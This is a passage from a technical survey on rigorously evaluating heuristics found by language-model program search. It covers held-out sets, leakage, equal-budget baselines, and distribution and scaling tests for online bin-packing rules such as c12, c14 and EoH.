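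### Why image benchmarks survived reuse

Reusing test sets has done far less harm in practice than the worst case allows. Recht and colleagues tested image models on new images after the original test sets had been reused for a decade, and found that the models' ranking hardly changed. Mania and colleagues also cite Yadav and Bottou, who saw no overfitting on a new test set for MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits.

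Their own explanation is that the models resemble each other. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counted how often both models were right or both wrong on the same image. This happened on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if the models made independent mistakes. Models from two large automated searches on another image benchmark were also highly similar. A union bound that takes this similarity into account improves the guarantee about fourfold, and under a further assumption, by several orders of magnitude.

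Program search should benefit from the same effect, because most candidates descend from a few ancestors. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, measured the overlap between the cases solved by parents and by their revisions in 1,750 searches for prompts and short Python programs, with ten runs for each combination of task and method. On five tasks where the language model had to learn hidden rules from feedback, a revised version still solved 70% to 95% of the cases its parent solved.

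Their searches also overfitted only slightly. Each run scored at most 12 candidates on 16 to 36 examples, then evaluated the winner once on a separate set. When the search edited its best candidate so far, average accuracy on the scoring examples of those five tasks reached 97.1% after seven revisions. The winners averaged 94.3% on the held-out examples. Both sets contained the same categories of cases, so the gap of roughly 3 points is mostly luck from scoring on a finite sample.

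Similarity among candidates is reassuring for short searches on a few dozen instances, but much less so for a long search on five. It reduces the effective number of candidates, but that number has little effect on the inflation. Under the assumptions of the opening example, ten independent candidates on five instances would inflate the winner's score by 0.7 points, about half as much as 1,000 would. ImageNet's 50,000 images limited this inflation. The contest programs that lost ground on AtCoder's private tests show that related candidates can still overfit.

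### Three sets of instances

A researcher who can get enough instances usually divides them into three sets before the search begins, and then does not need any of these bounds to hold for the search.

1. The search set contains the scoring instances. Every candidate runs on it, and its scores decide which programs become parents.
2. The selection set is for choosing among a handful of finalists. The search never receives its results.
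3. The final set contains the held-out instances proper. The researcher opens it once, after choosing the winner, and runs the winner and a fixed baseline on it.

The selection set matters because the finalists' search scores are all inflated, by different amounts. Choosing the best of ten finalists on 100 fresh instances introduces a new bias, but it is only 0.15 points under the earlier assumptions, and the final set removes it too.

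Adding an instance to the scoring set takes far more computation than adding one to the selection or final set. In a search with a million candidates, one more scoring instance means a million more program runs, while one more selection instance means ten and one more final instance means two. A small final set is therefore rarely justified when a generator can produce new instances on demand.

The size of the held-back set should depend on how much the difference between the winner and the baseline varies. Suppose a new packing rule averages 1 percentage point less excess than best-fit, and this difference has a standard deviation of 2 points from list to list. A 95% confidence interval of ±0.5 points requires about 61 lists, and one of ±0.1 points requires about 1,540. Running both rules on the same lists is important because the difference between their scores usually varies less than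 either score does.

Pirazzini and Lange (2026), in *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares Using Language Models*, could use very few instances for this reason. They searched for fast programs that fit a linear relationship to data, scoring candidates on 20 randomly generated problems and holding back 10 others for the final test. Running times on the synthetic test problems stayed within 1% to 3% of their average. In one experiment, the discovered program was 1.42 times as fast as the best existing method, a difference far too large to arise by chance on ten such problems.

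Recommendation systems are at the other extreme. *Try Before You Evolve* (2026) describes a search for better recommendation models that uses two groups of users and then evaluates the winning model once on 9,716 others. On a ranking score between 0 and 1, that model scored 0.0050 (8.7%) higher than the one found by a rival system, Self-EvolveRec. The 99.8% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.0003 to 0.0101, so nearly ten thousand users were only just enough to separate the two models at that level.

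Pirazzini and Lange also used a selection set when they divided a search into several independent restarts. They timed the restarts' winners against each other on fresh problems, and on several occasions the ranking differed from the one in the search. They attribute this to noisy timing during the search, which had evaluated many programs in parallel on a shared machine. The selection stage helped mainly because its measurements were more careful. When optimizing running time, it is therefore worth timing the finalists again on a quiet machine, even if the problems hardly vary.

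Many studies use the same instances to direct the search and to choose the winner, and hold back only a final test set. *FunL2O* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) did this when searching for functions that describe an optimization problem to a neural network, which then predicts part of a solution or otherwise guides a conventional solver. Evaluating one function requires retraining the network, which takes about 15 minutes on a graphics processor, so each search tried only 48 functions. On the hardest class of problems, the network trained on 160 instances and the search ranked the functions on 40 others, which the paper calls validation instances. *FunL2O* then evaluated the chosen function on a separate test set, whose size the paper gives as 100 instances in one place and 40 elsewhere.

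Their results include an apparent case of overfitting to the validation instances. The handcrafted function remains a candidate throughout the search, which returns a new function only if it ranks higher on validation. A function that GPT-5.5 wrote for combinatorial auctions must therefore have ranked higher than the handcrafted one. On the test problems, however, the solver's final solutions with this function were on average 1.02% worse than the reference solution, compared with 0.42% with the handcrafted function and 0.84% without any network. Li and colleagues do not discuss this reversal, which could come from luck on 40 instances or from randomness in training the network. Either way, comparing the two functions again on fresh instances would have had a good chance of preventing the choice.

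The final set remains a valid test only if the researcher accepts the result. If they change the search after a disappointing score and try again, the final set has become another selection set, and they need new instances for the next final test.

### Several runs and an equal-budget baseline

A clean final set gives a reliable estimate for one program, but it does not show whether the search method would produce an equally good program next time. Yang and Shi ran the same search ten times on Banking77, a public set of customer questions to a bank. They wanted a prompt that sorts questions into 12 categories, whose names the model had to learn from feedback. The best prompts from the ten runs contained 6, 11, 4, 11, 7, 9, 4, 4, 0 and 0 of the names. A paper based on a single run would describe the method as successful or useless depending on whether it used the second run or the last.

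In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) studied this variation on a larger scale. They ran three search systems 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 iterations per run, and calculated the expected best score for every combination of runs and iterations. On Cloudcast, a task about sending data cheaply between cloud regions, a system called EvoX ranked last with one run per system and first with 40. Someone planning 40 runs would therefore have chosen the wrong system from a comparison based on one run each.

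The best division of the budget also varied. On a task about scheduling language model requests, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations, and OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 iterations. Oved and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet predict the right division without trying many.

Keeping the best of 40 runs is another round of selection, so it inflates the score again, as in the opening example. For a task whose evaluator draws a random workload each time, Oved and colleagues re-evaluated the best program from each run to remove the luck of a single draw. More runs can also uncover faults in the evaluator. Two of one system's 40 runs produced programs that scored about four times higher than any earlier result by scheduling only one of 100 transactions.

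A search also needs a baseline that shows what the feedback contributes. The simplest is the best of an equal number of programs written by the same language model, each from the same starting point and without seeing any results. Li and colleagues tested this baseline on a task in which the network gives a solver a better starting solution. The handcrafted function saved 35.9% of solver iterations, the best of 48 independent attempts saved 44.4%, and the function from the full search saved 52.2%. Taking the best of 48 attempts therefore achieved slightly over half of the full search's improvement over the handcrafted function. In a separate comparison on the same task, adding an equal number of random projections (random mixtures of existing features) achieved about three-quarters of the evolved function's improvement.

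Independent sampling also performed well against search in two other studies. Pirazzini and Lange compared a 200-step search with 200 independent samples. In *CO-Bench*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested several search methods on 36 optimization problems, with 64 candidates per method and a final score on hidden test data. Yang and Shi used a slightly different baseline, which restarts from the initial version every time but may use information about some of its failures.

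| Study | Measure | Independent attempts | Search that builds on earlier results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | solver iterations saved | 44.4% | 52.2% |
| Pirazzini and Lange | speed relative to the starting program | 1.48 times | 1.71 times |
| Sun and colleagues | average score, where 1 matches the best known solutions | 0.774 | 0.842 (FunSearch) |
| Yang and Shi | held-out accuracy, average of seven tasks | 63.3% | 94.6% |

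The difference in the last row is large partly because of the choice of tasks. On most tasks, Yang and Shi had removed important rules from the starting version, which favours a method that can collect the rules one by one. On two further tasks from public benchmarks, building on earlier results added only 9 percentage points on average across four kinds of feedback. In the study by Sun and colleagues, two elaborate methods scored 0.753 and 0.762, below independent sampling. That study used o3-mini, a language model from early 2025, and a newer model could change the ranking.

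Comparing methods on equal budgets requires deciding what to count. *Try Before You Evolve* gives each of five methods one hour of GPU time, including failed jobs and short trials, but does not equalize how much text the language models produce. Yang and Shi count evaluations and report the amount of text separately. In GEPA, a well-known system for improving prompts, they found that checking candidates accounted for 85% to 98% of the text processed, and writing new ones for the rest. A baseline with an equal number of proposals could therefore process a very different total amount of text.

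Such controls are still rare in some fields. *Lineage Is Memory* summarizes a separate audit by Yang and Shi of 27 systems that automatically improve recommendation and ranking software. None had run an equal-budget search that samples at random or always restarts from the initial version, and none had reported how results on a sealed test set vary between searches. *DualEvolve* (2026), a more recent recommendation system, gives three search frameworks the same 12 hours and opens the test data only after the final selection. But it runs each framework only once per setting. Its significance tests retrain the selected models with three random initializations, which measures variation in training, not between searches. The three repetitions in *FunL2O* have the same limitation.

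### How held-out instances leak

A held-out set can lose its independence even if nobody decides to reuse it, most directly when a candidate program reads the test files. *DualEvolve* checks each program's code before running it and rejects system calls and file operations that could reach the evaluation data. *FunL2O* forbids access to files, networks, reference solutions and other solvers, and gives the language model that writes the functions only average validation results. These checks are worth the effort because Ai and colleagues found that evaluator files were readable in several current systems. Storing the final set on a machine that the search cannot reach is safer.

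Showing the language model individual scoring instances is legitimate, but it can encourage overfitting to them. Yang and Shi asked a model to improve a small program that converts durations such as "1h 30m" to seconds. When the model saw no results, it often wrote a general converter, and the winning programs got 63% of held-out cases right. When it saw the same four failures in every round and always restarted from the original program, it concentrated on the formats in those examples, and accuracy fell to 56%. When it instead built on the best program so far, the failures it saw changed as the program improved, and accuracy reached 96%.

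People can also carry information from held-out examples into the design of a method. After their first results on Banking77, Yang and Shi read the logs and noticed that held-out accuracy closely followed the number of category names in the prompt. They added one sentence telling the model to copy such facts from the feedback, then reran the experiment on the same data. Held-out accuracy rose from 37% to 86%. The improvement is too large to be luck, and the pattern in the logs explains it, but the held-out results had influenced the choice of change. Yang and Shi handled this well by registering the second experiment separately and describing it as a follow-up to what they had seen. They also tried the added sentence on a second benchmark, where accuracy fell from 65% to 59%.

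The language model may have been trained on the benchmark, and this leak is the hardest to rule out. Most of the problems in *CO-Bench* come from OR-Library, which researchers have used since 1990. The agents cannot open the test data, but the underlying instances and their best known solutions have been public for decades. Splitting an old public benchmark into three sets does not prevent this leak, because the model may have been trained on all three.

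Pirazzini and Lange say that their discovered programs often recombine techniques familiar to experts. That weakens a claim of novelty, but a well-known technique, unlike a remembered solution to one particular instance, will work just as well on new problems. Reading the winning program's code for suspicious constants can reveal a remembered solution, though a setting that happens to suit a famous benchmark may look ordinary.

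Running the model without any feedback roughly shows what it learned in training. In Yang and Shi's study, the model scored 100% this way on a date-rewriting task and 90% on ScoNe, a public test of reasoning about negation. These scores could reflect general ability or memory, but in either case the search contributed little. On Banking77, which has been public since 2020, the model scored 0%, so it at least did not reproduce the category names unprompted. Newly generated instances are a better safeguard against memorization. For problems without a realistic generator, instances collected after the model's training ended are also a better safeguard.

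### Contests as outside tests

Contest organizers can provide test instances that the researcher neither chose nor saw before submitting a program, and they give every entrant the same time limit. AtCoder's private tests exposed overfitting in this way. Contests protect best against overfitting when entrants submit only once. A leaderboard that returns a score after every submission is a reused held-out set, and entrants who submit often can overfit to it.

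In *CO-Bench*, an agent works with a development set and submits up to 64 programs to an independent scoring service. The program with the best development score is run on the hidden test set, with 10 seconds per instance. For comparison, the researchers spent about half an hour per problem choosing and tuning conventional solvers on the same development data. FunSearch had a higher average score than those solvers, 0.842 against 0.797, but it produced valid answers on every test instance for only 50% of the problems, compared with 61% for the conventional solvers. Because programs were selected by average score, some of the chosen ones may have failed on development instances too. A user who cannot tolerate invalid answers should therefore consider only programs that give valid answers on every selection instance, and report failures on the final set separately from the average.

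## Testing on other item distributions

Held-out lists from the generator used in a search contain the same kind of items, so testing whether a packing rule works on other kinds requires items from other sources. Sim and colleagues tested rules from FunSearch and *Evolution of Heuristics* this way, and most of their design is worth copying.

### Ten rules on 12 datasets

Sim and colleagues compared five evolved rules with five hand-written ones on 6,064 lists. Two of the evolved rules are c12 and c14, which they call FS1 and FSW. A third, FS2, also came from FunSearch and used the same training lists as c12. The fourth, EoH, is the *Evolution of Heuristics* rule discussed earlier, and the fifth, EoC, came from a variant of that search that evolves only code, without a description of the idea in words. The hand-written rules were first-fit, best-fit, worst-fit, next-fit (which keeps a single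 bin open) and almost-worst-fit (which tries the second-emptiest bin first).

The 12 datasets differ widely, with bin capacities from 50 to 1.5 million and lists of up to a million items. Some were designed for packing with the whole list known in advance, and their items appear in the order of an optimal packing. An online rule would benefit from that order, so the researchers shuffled those lists. They shuffled each of these lists only once, so chance has some effect on the results for the smallest dataset, which has ten lists.

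The ten rules were compared on three measures. The first is the average number of excess bins. The second, Falkenauer's fitness, raises the filled fraction of each bin to a power and averages the results, which rewards full bins. With a power of 2 and a capacity of 10, bins filled to 10 and 4 score 0.58, while bins filled to 7 and 7 score 0.49. The third is the percentage of lists on which a rule uses the fewest bins, including ties.

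| Rule | Training items | Excess bins on similar items | Best-fit on the same lists | Result on the 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c12 | uniform | 2.47% | 4.94% | second overall |
| FS2 | uniform | 3.84% | 4.94% | best on one dataset, eighth overall |
| c14 | Weibull | 0.69% | 4.14% | worst on every dataset |
| EoH | Weibull | 0.75% | 4.14% | never best, never worst |
| EoC | Weibull | not listed | not listed | best on one dataset, fourth overall |

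All four listed rules beat best-fit in the "similar items" columns, which cover lists of 1,000 items (uniform) and 5,000 items (Weibull). On the 12 datasets, best-fit ranked first overall, with an average excess of 5.85%. c14 averaged 113.21%, or about twice as many bins as best-fit. It came last even on the one Weibull dataset, which has c14's usual capacity of 100 but different Weibull parameters.

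The evolved rules did well in some cases. c12 stayed close to best-fit on most datasets, FS2 won outright on the Scholl_1 dataset, and EoC won on the Weibull dataset. On the median dataset, EoC won or tied on half the lists, compared with 92% for best-fit and 18% for first-fit. Liu and colleagues had found EoH consistently better than EoC on Weibull lists, but EoC was better on this suite.

The overall ranks depend on how the datasets are combined. FS2 is eighth in the paper's bar chart, which adds up the figures for the 12 datasets, but EoH is eighth in its conclusion, which uses average excess. The figures 113.21 and 5.85 must be averages, because best-fit has an excess of 9.6% on the Schwerin_1 dataset alone. A plain average of the 12 figures would rank the rules in the same order as their sum, so both ranks can be right only if the average gives larger datasets more weight. One dataset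 of randomly generated lists makes up 63% of the suite and would dominate an average over lists.

The measures can also rank rules differently. On Schwerin_1, EoH won or tied on 81% of the lists, but its average excess was 10.3%, worse than the 9.6% of four other rules.

### Constants that depend on the scale

The code of FS2 and c12 may explain part of this pattern. Multiplying every item size and the bin capacity by ten leaves a packing problem unchanged. First-fit and best-fit make the same choices after this scaling, but FS2 does not.

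FS2 gives each bin with enough room the score $1000-b(b-s)$, where $b$ is the free space in the bin and $s$ is the item size. For the fullest of these bins, it then multiplies the score by $s$ and subtracts $(b-s)^4$. If the capacity is 150, an item of size 40 arrives, and the only open bin has 45 units free, the open bin scores 30,375 and an empty bin scores −15,500, so FS2 puts the item in the open bin. If the capacity, item size and free space are all ten times larger, the open bin scores about −14.9 million and an empty bin about −1.6 million, so FS2 opens a new bin. Scholl_1, the dataset on which FS2 won, has capacities between 100 and 150, close to those of FS2's training lists.

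c12 also has fixed thresholds, but they do less harm on large bins. At a capacity of 10,000, few placements leave less than 22 units free. In all other cases c12 uses the earliest bin with enough room, exactly as first-fit does. Its second place may therefore owe more to this fallback than to anything the search discovered.

Dividing all sizes by a common factor before the test, so that the capacity matches the one used in the search, removes this problem and leaves only the effect of the item distribution.

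### Retuning the constants

A rule can fail on new items because it has the wrong constants for them or the wrong form (the quantities it compares and how it combines them). c12 uses only the space left after a placement, so if the right choice also depends on the item's size, no set of thresholds will fix it. Retuning only the constants can show whether the constants or the form caused the failure.

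Sim and colleagues retuned the rules with irace, a tool that tries many settings and concentrates on the promising ones. For each rule, irace had 5,000 evaluations and five lists. EoC has only two constants, so they tried every combination and found no improvement. For the other four rules, average excess across the suite changed by at most 2.5%, and for c12 and EoH it got worse. They suggested the rules are so specialized that "no amount of tuning can address this".

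The experiment does not support such a strong conclusion. The five lists came from each rule's original training distribution, so irace did not tune the constants for the new datasets. Irace also made c12 worse on familiar items, more than doubling its excess on uniform lists of 1,000 items to 5.16%, slightly above best-fit's. C12 had started with better constants, but irace did not find them. Five lists may have been too few to tune a rule with ten thresholds.

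Tuning on the distribution of interest has worked well elsewhere, as with the ab-rules of Herrmann and Pallez. *Heuristic generation via parameter tuning for online bin packing* used irace to fill in a policy matrix, the kind of score table that Asta and colleagues evolved, and the tuned matrix beat the standard hand-written rules on various kinds of lists. Both ab-rules and policy matrices can suit many distributions once their constants are set.

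A more informative retuning test would first check, as a control, that the tuner can start from other constants and recover the rule's original performance on its original distribution. If it can, the next step is to retune the rule on lists from the new distribution and compare it with best-fit on other lists from that distribution. If the rule regains its lead, its original constants were wrong for the new distribution. If it stays behind, its form is probably wrong for those items, and more tuning is unlikely to help.

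### Mapping where each rule wins

A dataset may contain several kinds of item list, so even a table with one row per dataset may not show which kinds suit which rule. Instance space analysis places every instance on a two-dimensional map, with similar instances close together. Smith-Miles and Muñoz (2022) describe the method as iterative in *Instance Space Analysis for Algorithm Testing*.

1. Run all the algorithms on all the instances, and compute features of each instance, such as the average item size.
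2. Select the features that are related to performance, and project the instances onto a plane so that features and performance change as steadily as possible across it.
3. Train a model to predict which algorithm will do best at each point.
4. Mark each algorithm's footprint, the region where it should perform well. A large footprint indicates robustness, provided that it contains many instances and few contrary results.
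5. Look for empty regions inside the boundary of what is theoretically possible.
6. Generate instances for those regions and repeat from step 2.

The empty regions show which kinds of instance a test of a discovered rule has missed. The software was originally for MATLAB, and *instancespace* (2025) provides a Python version.

Sim and colleagues made their map from lists produced by an evolutionary algorithm. For each rule, the algorithm rearranged items of size 20 to 100 until that rule needed fewer bins than any other. It found 100 such lists for every rule except next-fit, for which it found none. The researchers treated each of the 900 lists as a time series, computed 209 features, kept ten and used them to project the lists onto a plane. Lists on which an evolved rule did best mostly lay apart from those on which a hand-written rule did best. The lists for each Weibull-trained rule occupied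 a separate region, while those for c12 and FS2 shared a region with the lists for best-fit.

These regions show where a rule can win, but not how often it does. c14 won only one of the 6,064 independent lists, yet it has as many points on the map as best-fit because the evolutionary algorithm ran until it had 100 lists for each rule. Measuring a footprint's practical value requires lists chosen without regard to which rule wins on them.

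The researchers also checked how well each rule did on lists it had not won. The table gives the share of those lists on which the rule came within 1% of the fewest bins.

| Rule | Evolved lists | Independent datasets |
|---|---|---|
| FS2 | 28% | 27% |
| c12 | 20% | 30% |
| best-fit | 12% | 40% |
| EoC | 10% | 13% |
| first-fit | 9% | 20% |
| EoH | 1% | 1.3% |
| c14 | 0% | 0.07% |

FS2 ranks first on the evolved lists because their item sizes come from the uniform distribution on which FunSearch trained it. The evolutionary algorithm changed only the order of the items. On the independent datasets, where item sizes vary widely, FS2 falls to third by this measure and eighth by summed excess. It is still near the best result about as often, so its low rank on summed excess must come from lists on which it does badly.

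### Jack of all trades or master of one

Researchers studied this trade-off long before language models wrote packing rules. Burke, Hyde and colleagues (2007), in *Automatic heuristic generation with genetic programming*, asked whether to evolve "a jack-of-all-trades or a master of one". They found that genetic programming, a genetic algorithm that builds formulas from simple operations, could produce either rules that compete with human designs on a range of problems or rules that excel on one subset, depending on the training instances. They also argued that average performance over all possible packing problems matters only to a user whose work resembles that whole set.

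Hyde (2010), in *A Genetic Programming Hyper-Heuristic Approach to Automated Packing*, examined the same question with seven nested classes of items. Every list had 120 items, and the bin capacity was always 150. The widest class had item sizes from 10 to 89, two middle classes each covered half of that range, and four narrow classes each covered a quarter. Hyde evolved 50 rules for each class on 20 lists, then tested all 350 rules on new lists from every class.

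Most rules performed about as well as best-fit on new lists from their own class. Only 14 were significantly better, all from the narrow classes. Specialists for items of 10 to 29 and 70 to 89 beat the rules evolved on the wider classes. But for items of 50 to 69, the rules trained on the widest class beat the specialists, and 21 of the 50 specialists were significantly worse than best-fit. Narrow training therefore helps only if the class has some regularity that a rule can exploit and best-fit does not.

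One of Hyde's rules shows why testing only the limits of the item sizes is not enough. The rule evolved on the class with the widest range of item sizes, and on the new lists from that class it used 835 bins while best-fit used 834. On lists with only items of sizes 10 to 29, it used 2,400 bins while best-fit used 326. When all the items were small, the rule always scored an empty bin above a partly filled one, so it put each of the 2,400 items in its own bin. The training lists had included all these sizes, but always mixed with larger items.

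Some rules failed more seriously by overfilling bins. Hyde's program allowed rules to place an item in any bin and penalized illegal placements during the search. The evolved rules stayed within capacity on the item sizes used in the search, but some exceeded it on other sizes, most often when rules evolved for small items were applied to large ones. FunSearch's program prevents this failure by giving a rule only the bins with enough room. Enforcing a constraint in fixed code, where possible, is safer than leaving it to the search.

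Brownlee, Woodward and Veerapen (2018), in *Relating Training Instances to Automatic Design of Algorithms for Bin Packing*, looked for properties of a training set that lead to general rules. They evolved 30 rules on each of 30 training sets and ran every rule on 3,581 lists. Best-fit matched the best known result, meaning the fewest bins, on 65% of the lists, so they focused on the 1,243 lists where some evolved rule had beaten it. Even the rules from the most general training sets achieved the best known result on only about 10% of these lists on average.

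Training sets whose lists varied more in length tended to produce more general rules. So did sets on which simple rules, ranging from best-fit to worst-fit, used widely varying numbers of bins. Brownlee and colleagues interpret this as evidence that narrow training sets produce specialized rules, but some of their narrow sets gave the search nothing to specialize in. On Schwerin_1, whose lists are all alike, all 30 searches returned a rule that gives every bin the same score, which is equivalent to first-fit.

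Stronger language models do not remove the problem. *SimpleEvol* (2026) compared models of different ability on flow-shop scheduling, in which every job passes through the same series of machines. Stronger models generally produced better heuristics on 64 held-out synthetic instances, but that pattern changed on the Taillard benchmark, a more varied public collection. The paper suggests that stronger models may also be better at exploiting regularities in the synthetic distribution. It adds that the usual tests for route-planning heuristics would not reveal this, because they mainly change the problem size and keep the same uniform generator.

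### When a specialist is worth having

A search that costs $K$ pays for itself after $K/(gv)$ bins, where $v$ is the cost of each bin and $g$ is the fraction of bins the resulting specialist saves. At the upper estimate of $1,400 for a FunSearch experiment, with a 2% saving and a cost of $5 per bin, that is 14,000 bins. A large warehouse might use that many in a few days, while a small shop might never do so. Newer systems that need fewer model calls recover their cost after fewer bins.

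The stability of the inputs can matter more than the cost of the search. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the work has unfamiliar items, on which the specialist uses a fraction $\ell$ more bins than best-fit. The specialist is better only if

$$(1-q)\,g>q\,\ell,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q<\frac{g}{g+\ell}.$$

For c14, the gain $g$ is about 3.3% on Weibull lists of 5,000 items. If the 12 datasets stand in for unfamiliar items, the loss $\ell$ is about 101%, so c14 loses its advantage once just over 3% of the work shifts to unfamiliar items. A rule that gains 2% on familiar items and loses 2% on unfamiliar ones would keep its advantage until half the work had shifted.

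A user can limit these losses by simulating best-fit on the same incoming items and switching to it when the specialist does worse. The comparison should cover long stretches, because rules like c12 keep more bins open at first and make up for it later. A user can also keep several specialists and choose among them for each list. *MOSAIC* (2026) evolves such a set, with rules for different regions of the instance space, while *RAISE* (2026) trains a rule to handle limited shifts in the distribution.

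It makes sense to tune a simple template such as the ab-rules before running any search, because the user can retune it with almost no effort if the item distribution changes.

### Choosing test distributions and baselines

The following procedure avoids the main weaknesses of the studies above. It assumes that the search is over and the rule is final.

1. Describe the target population before testing: the bin capacity, the mix of item sizes, the length of the lists and the order in which items arrive. Rescale the sizes if the capacity differs from the one used in the search.
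2. Run the rule on new lists from the training distribution. If it no longer beats the baseline there, its original lead was probably luck, and tests on other distributions will be hard to interpret.
3. Change one property at a time, such as the smallest item or the spread of sizes. Include lists that use only part of the training range, and lists in which all items have the same size. These would have exposed Hyde's rule and the failures of c12 on items of size 70.
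4. Add datasets that other people collected for other purposes, and real data from the intended use if there is any. When a dataset lists its items in an artificial order, shuffle each list several times and average the results.
5. Compute simple features of every list, including the number of bins that first-fit, best-fit and worst-fit need. Plot the training and test lists together, and generate more lists wherever the target population has a gap.
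6. Compare the rule with best-fit and with a small template such as the ab-rules, tuned separately for each distribution on lists that are not in the test. If the item sizes come from a finite set, include the self-organizing rule of Csirik and colleagues.
7. Report the excess for every dataset, the share of lists won and the worst result. If an overall average is necessary, weight the datasets by how common such lists are in the target population, because the number of lists in a public dataset has nothing to do with how often a user will meet them.

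## Testing on larger and smaller problems

A rule that works on new kinds of items can still fail on longer lists or bigger bins. Searches usually score candidate rules at only one or two problem sizes, and a rule can come to depend on those sizes in four ways.

1. It contains absolute constants, as FS2 and c12 do.
2. It has a start-up cost. A packing rule may open extra bins early in return for tighter fits later, and only a long list repays them.
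3. Its structure fits one shape. The policy matrix that Özcan and Parkes evolved for capacity 40 has no entry for an item of size 50 in a larger bin.
4. Its running time grows faster than the baseline's. The rule is then affordable at the size used in the search and too slow at the size a user needs.

### The rescaling test

Multiplying the capacity and every item size by ten does not change a packing problem or best-fit's choices, but it can change the choices of a rule like FS2. Rescaling is therefore a simple test for any discovered rule. If the rule makes different choices on the original and rescaled lists, its constants depend on the units.

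c12 fails this test on the earlier list of 90, 50, 60 and 100, which it packs into two full bins of capacity 150. When the sizes and the capacity are ten times larger, putting the 500 with the 900 leaves 100 units. This is far above the range of 8 to 21 that c12 avoids, so the rule puts the two items together and needs three bins, as best-fit does.

When a problem with whole-number sizes is scaled up by ten, the space left in a bin is always a multiple of 10. c12 then chooses a perfect fit if there is one, and otherwise the earliest bin that would have at least 30 units left. In the original units, this means it never leaves gaps of 1 or 2 instead of avoiding gaps of 8 to 21, which makes it a different heuristic, much closer to first-fit.

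The test is to run the heuristic on a list and on a rescaled copy, then compare the placements. It needs no new data, baseline or lower bound. Comparing only the number of bins is a weaker test, because two different packings can use the same number.

Writing the thresholds as fractions of the capacity makes a rule pass the test. For c12, they would be about 5% and 15%. The constants may still be wrong for bigger bins, because the right upper threshold depends on the smallest item. If the capacity doubles to 300 and the items still range from 20 to 100, the fractional threshold rises to 44 while the smallest item stays at 20. Raising the capacity without scaling the items also puts more items in each bin, which makes it a different problem that needs a separate test.

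### Start-up costs

Burke, Hyde and colleagues studied the effect of list length in *The scalability of evolved on line bin packing heuristics* (2007), before language models wrote packing rules. A chapter with the same title in Hyde's thesis describes the experiment in detail. Genetic programming produced 90 rules for the capacity and item distribution that FunSearch later used for c12. Each search scored its candidates on 20 lists; 30 searches used the first 100 items of each list, 30 the first 250, and 30 all 500. Hyde then ran the 90 rules on 20 new lists of 100,000 items, for which best-fit needs 41,746 bins on average.

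| Items per training list | List length at which the rules overtake best-fit | Bins saved at 100,000 items | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | under 100 | 9.7 | 0.02% |
| 250 | about 125 | 394.7 | 0.9% |
| 500 | 200 to 250 | 612.7 | 1.5% |

All three groups still beat best-fit on lists at least 200 times as long as those used in the search. The rules trained on longer lists start further behind best-fit but eventually save far more bins. Hyde attributes this to the bins these rules keep open, the same mechanism as in c12. The number of open bins stays roughly constant while the number of well-filled bins keeps growing.

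A straight line describes this reasonably well. If a rule saves $r$ bins per item in the long run and has a start-up cost of $u$ bins, its advantage over best-fit on a list of $n$ items is about

$$A(n)=rn-u,$$

and it breaks even at $n=u/r$. For the rules trained on 500 items, $r$ is about 0.006 and the break-even point is near 225 items, so $u$ is only about 1.4 bins. Such a small cost is irrelevant on a list of 100,000 items but decides the comparison on a list of 150. c12, with its crossover near 90 items, behaves in the same way.

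Hyde's experiment does not completely isolate the effect of length. Twenty lists of 500 items contain five times as many items as twenty lists of 100, so the third group also had more data to learn from. A cleaner comparison would have used 100 lists of 100 items.

One rule in the thesis used 40,573 bins, 2.8% fewer than best-fit. It prefers bins where the item would leave a gap of at most about five units, then bins that the item would roughly half fill, and it avoids bins between these two cases. This is essentially the strategy that Herrmann and Pallez later found in c12.

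Hyde expected best-fit to be hard to beat on a mixture of many lengths, because any item could be the last. A user who knows the length of a list in advance can use best-fit for lists shorter than the break-even length and the evolved rule for longer ones.

### A grid of lengths and capacities

Liu and colleagues ran the most widely copied size test for packing rules. Their 2024 search, which used GPT-3.5, scored candidates only on Weibull lists of 5,000 items at capacity 100. They then compared the winner, EoH, with other rules, including FunSearch's c14, on lists of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 items at five capacities from 100 to 500, with five lists per setting.

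The table gives the excess at the smallest and largest capacities, with the approximate number of extra bins in brackets. The bin counts are based on the lower bounds that *HiFo-Prompt* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) gives for the lists of 5,000 items, and on the assumption that these bounds grow in proportion to list length.

| Capacity | Items | Best-fit | c14 | EoH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 4.87% (20) | 3.78% (15) | 2.24% (9) |
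| 100 | 5,000 | 4.08% (82) | 0.80% (16) | 0.80% (16) |
| 100 | 10,000 | 4.09% (164) | 0.33% (13) | 0.61% (24) |
| 500 | 1,000 | 4.50% (15) | 6.75% (23) | 2.13% (7) |
| 500 | 5,000 | 3.91% (66) | 1.47% (25) | 0.78% (13) |
| 500 | 10,000 | 3.95% (133) | 0.74% (25) | 0.61% (21) |

EoH has the lower excess in most settings, but c14 wins on lists of 10,000 items at capacities 100, 200 and 300. (The text of the paper mentions only the first of these.) Judging by the numbers in brackets, c14 wastes about 15 bins at capacity 100 and 25 at capacity 500, almost regardless of the length of the list. EoH wastes fewer bins on short lists but another 1.5 to 2 for every 1,000 items added, so c14 eventually overtakes it. If both trends continue, this happens at capacity 500 at about 13,000 items, slightly more than in the longest lists tested. A different choice of longest list could therefore have changed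 the ranking.

The same initial overhead makes c14 a poor choice for packing shorter lists into large bins. With 1,000 items and a bin capacity of 500, it does worse than both best-fit and first-fit. Interpolating between the settings suggests that it needs about 1,600 items to match best-fit.

Testing at different bin capacities is close to testing on rescaled instances, because the items grow with the bins. The lower bounds imply an average item size of about 40 at capacity 100 and at most 169 at capacity 500. The rescaling is not exact, since the average item shrinks from about 40% of the capacity to at most 34%.

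EoH's formula helps explain its stability along this axis. For an item of size $s$ that leaves $d$ units in a bin with $b$ units free, the main term is $(s/b)\sqrt d$. Multiplying all item and bin sizes by $k$ multiplies this term by $\sqrt k$ for every bin, so the order of the bins stays the same. Only the bonus of 0.5 and the exponential term, which matters for gaps of a unit or two, make this order depend on the scale. In c14, one part of the score grows by a factor of $k$, another stays the same and a third shrinks by a factor of $k$, so the balance between them shifts with the scale. This probably contributes to c14's higher start-up overhead in big bins.

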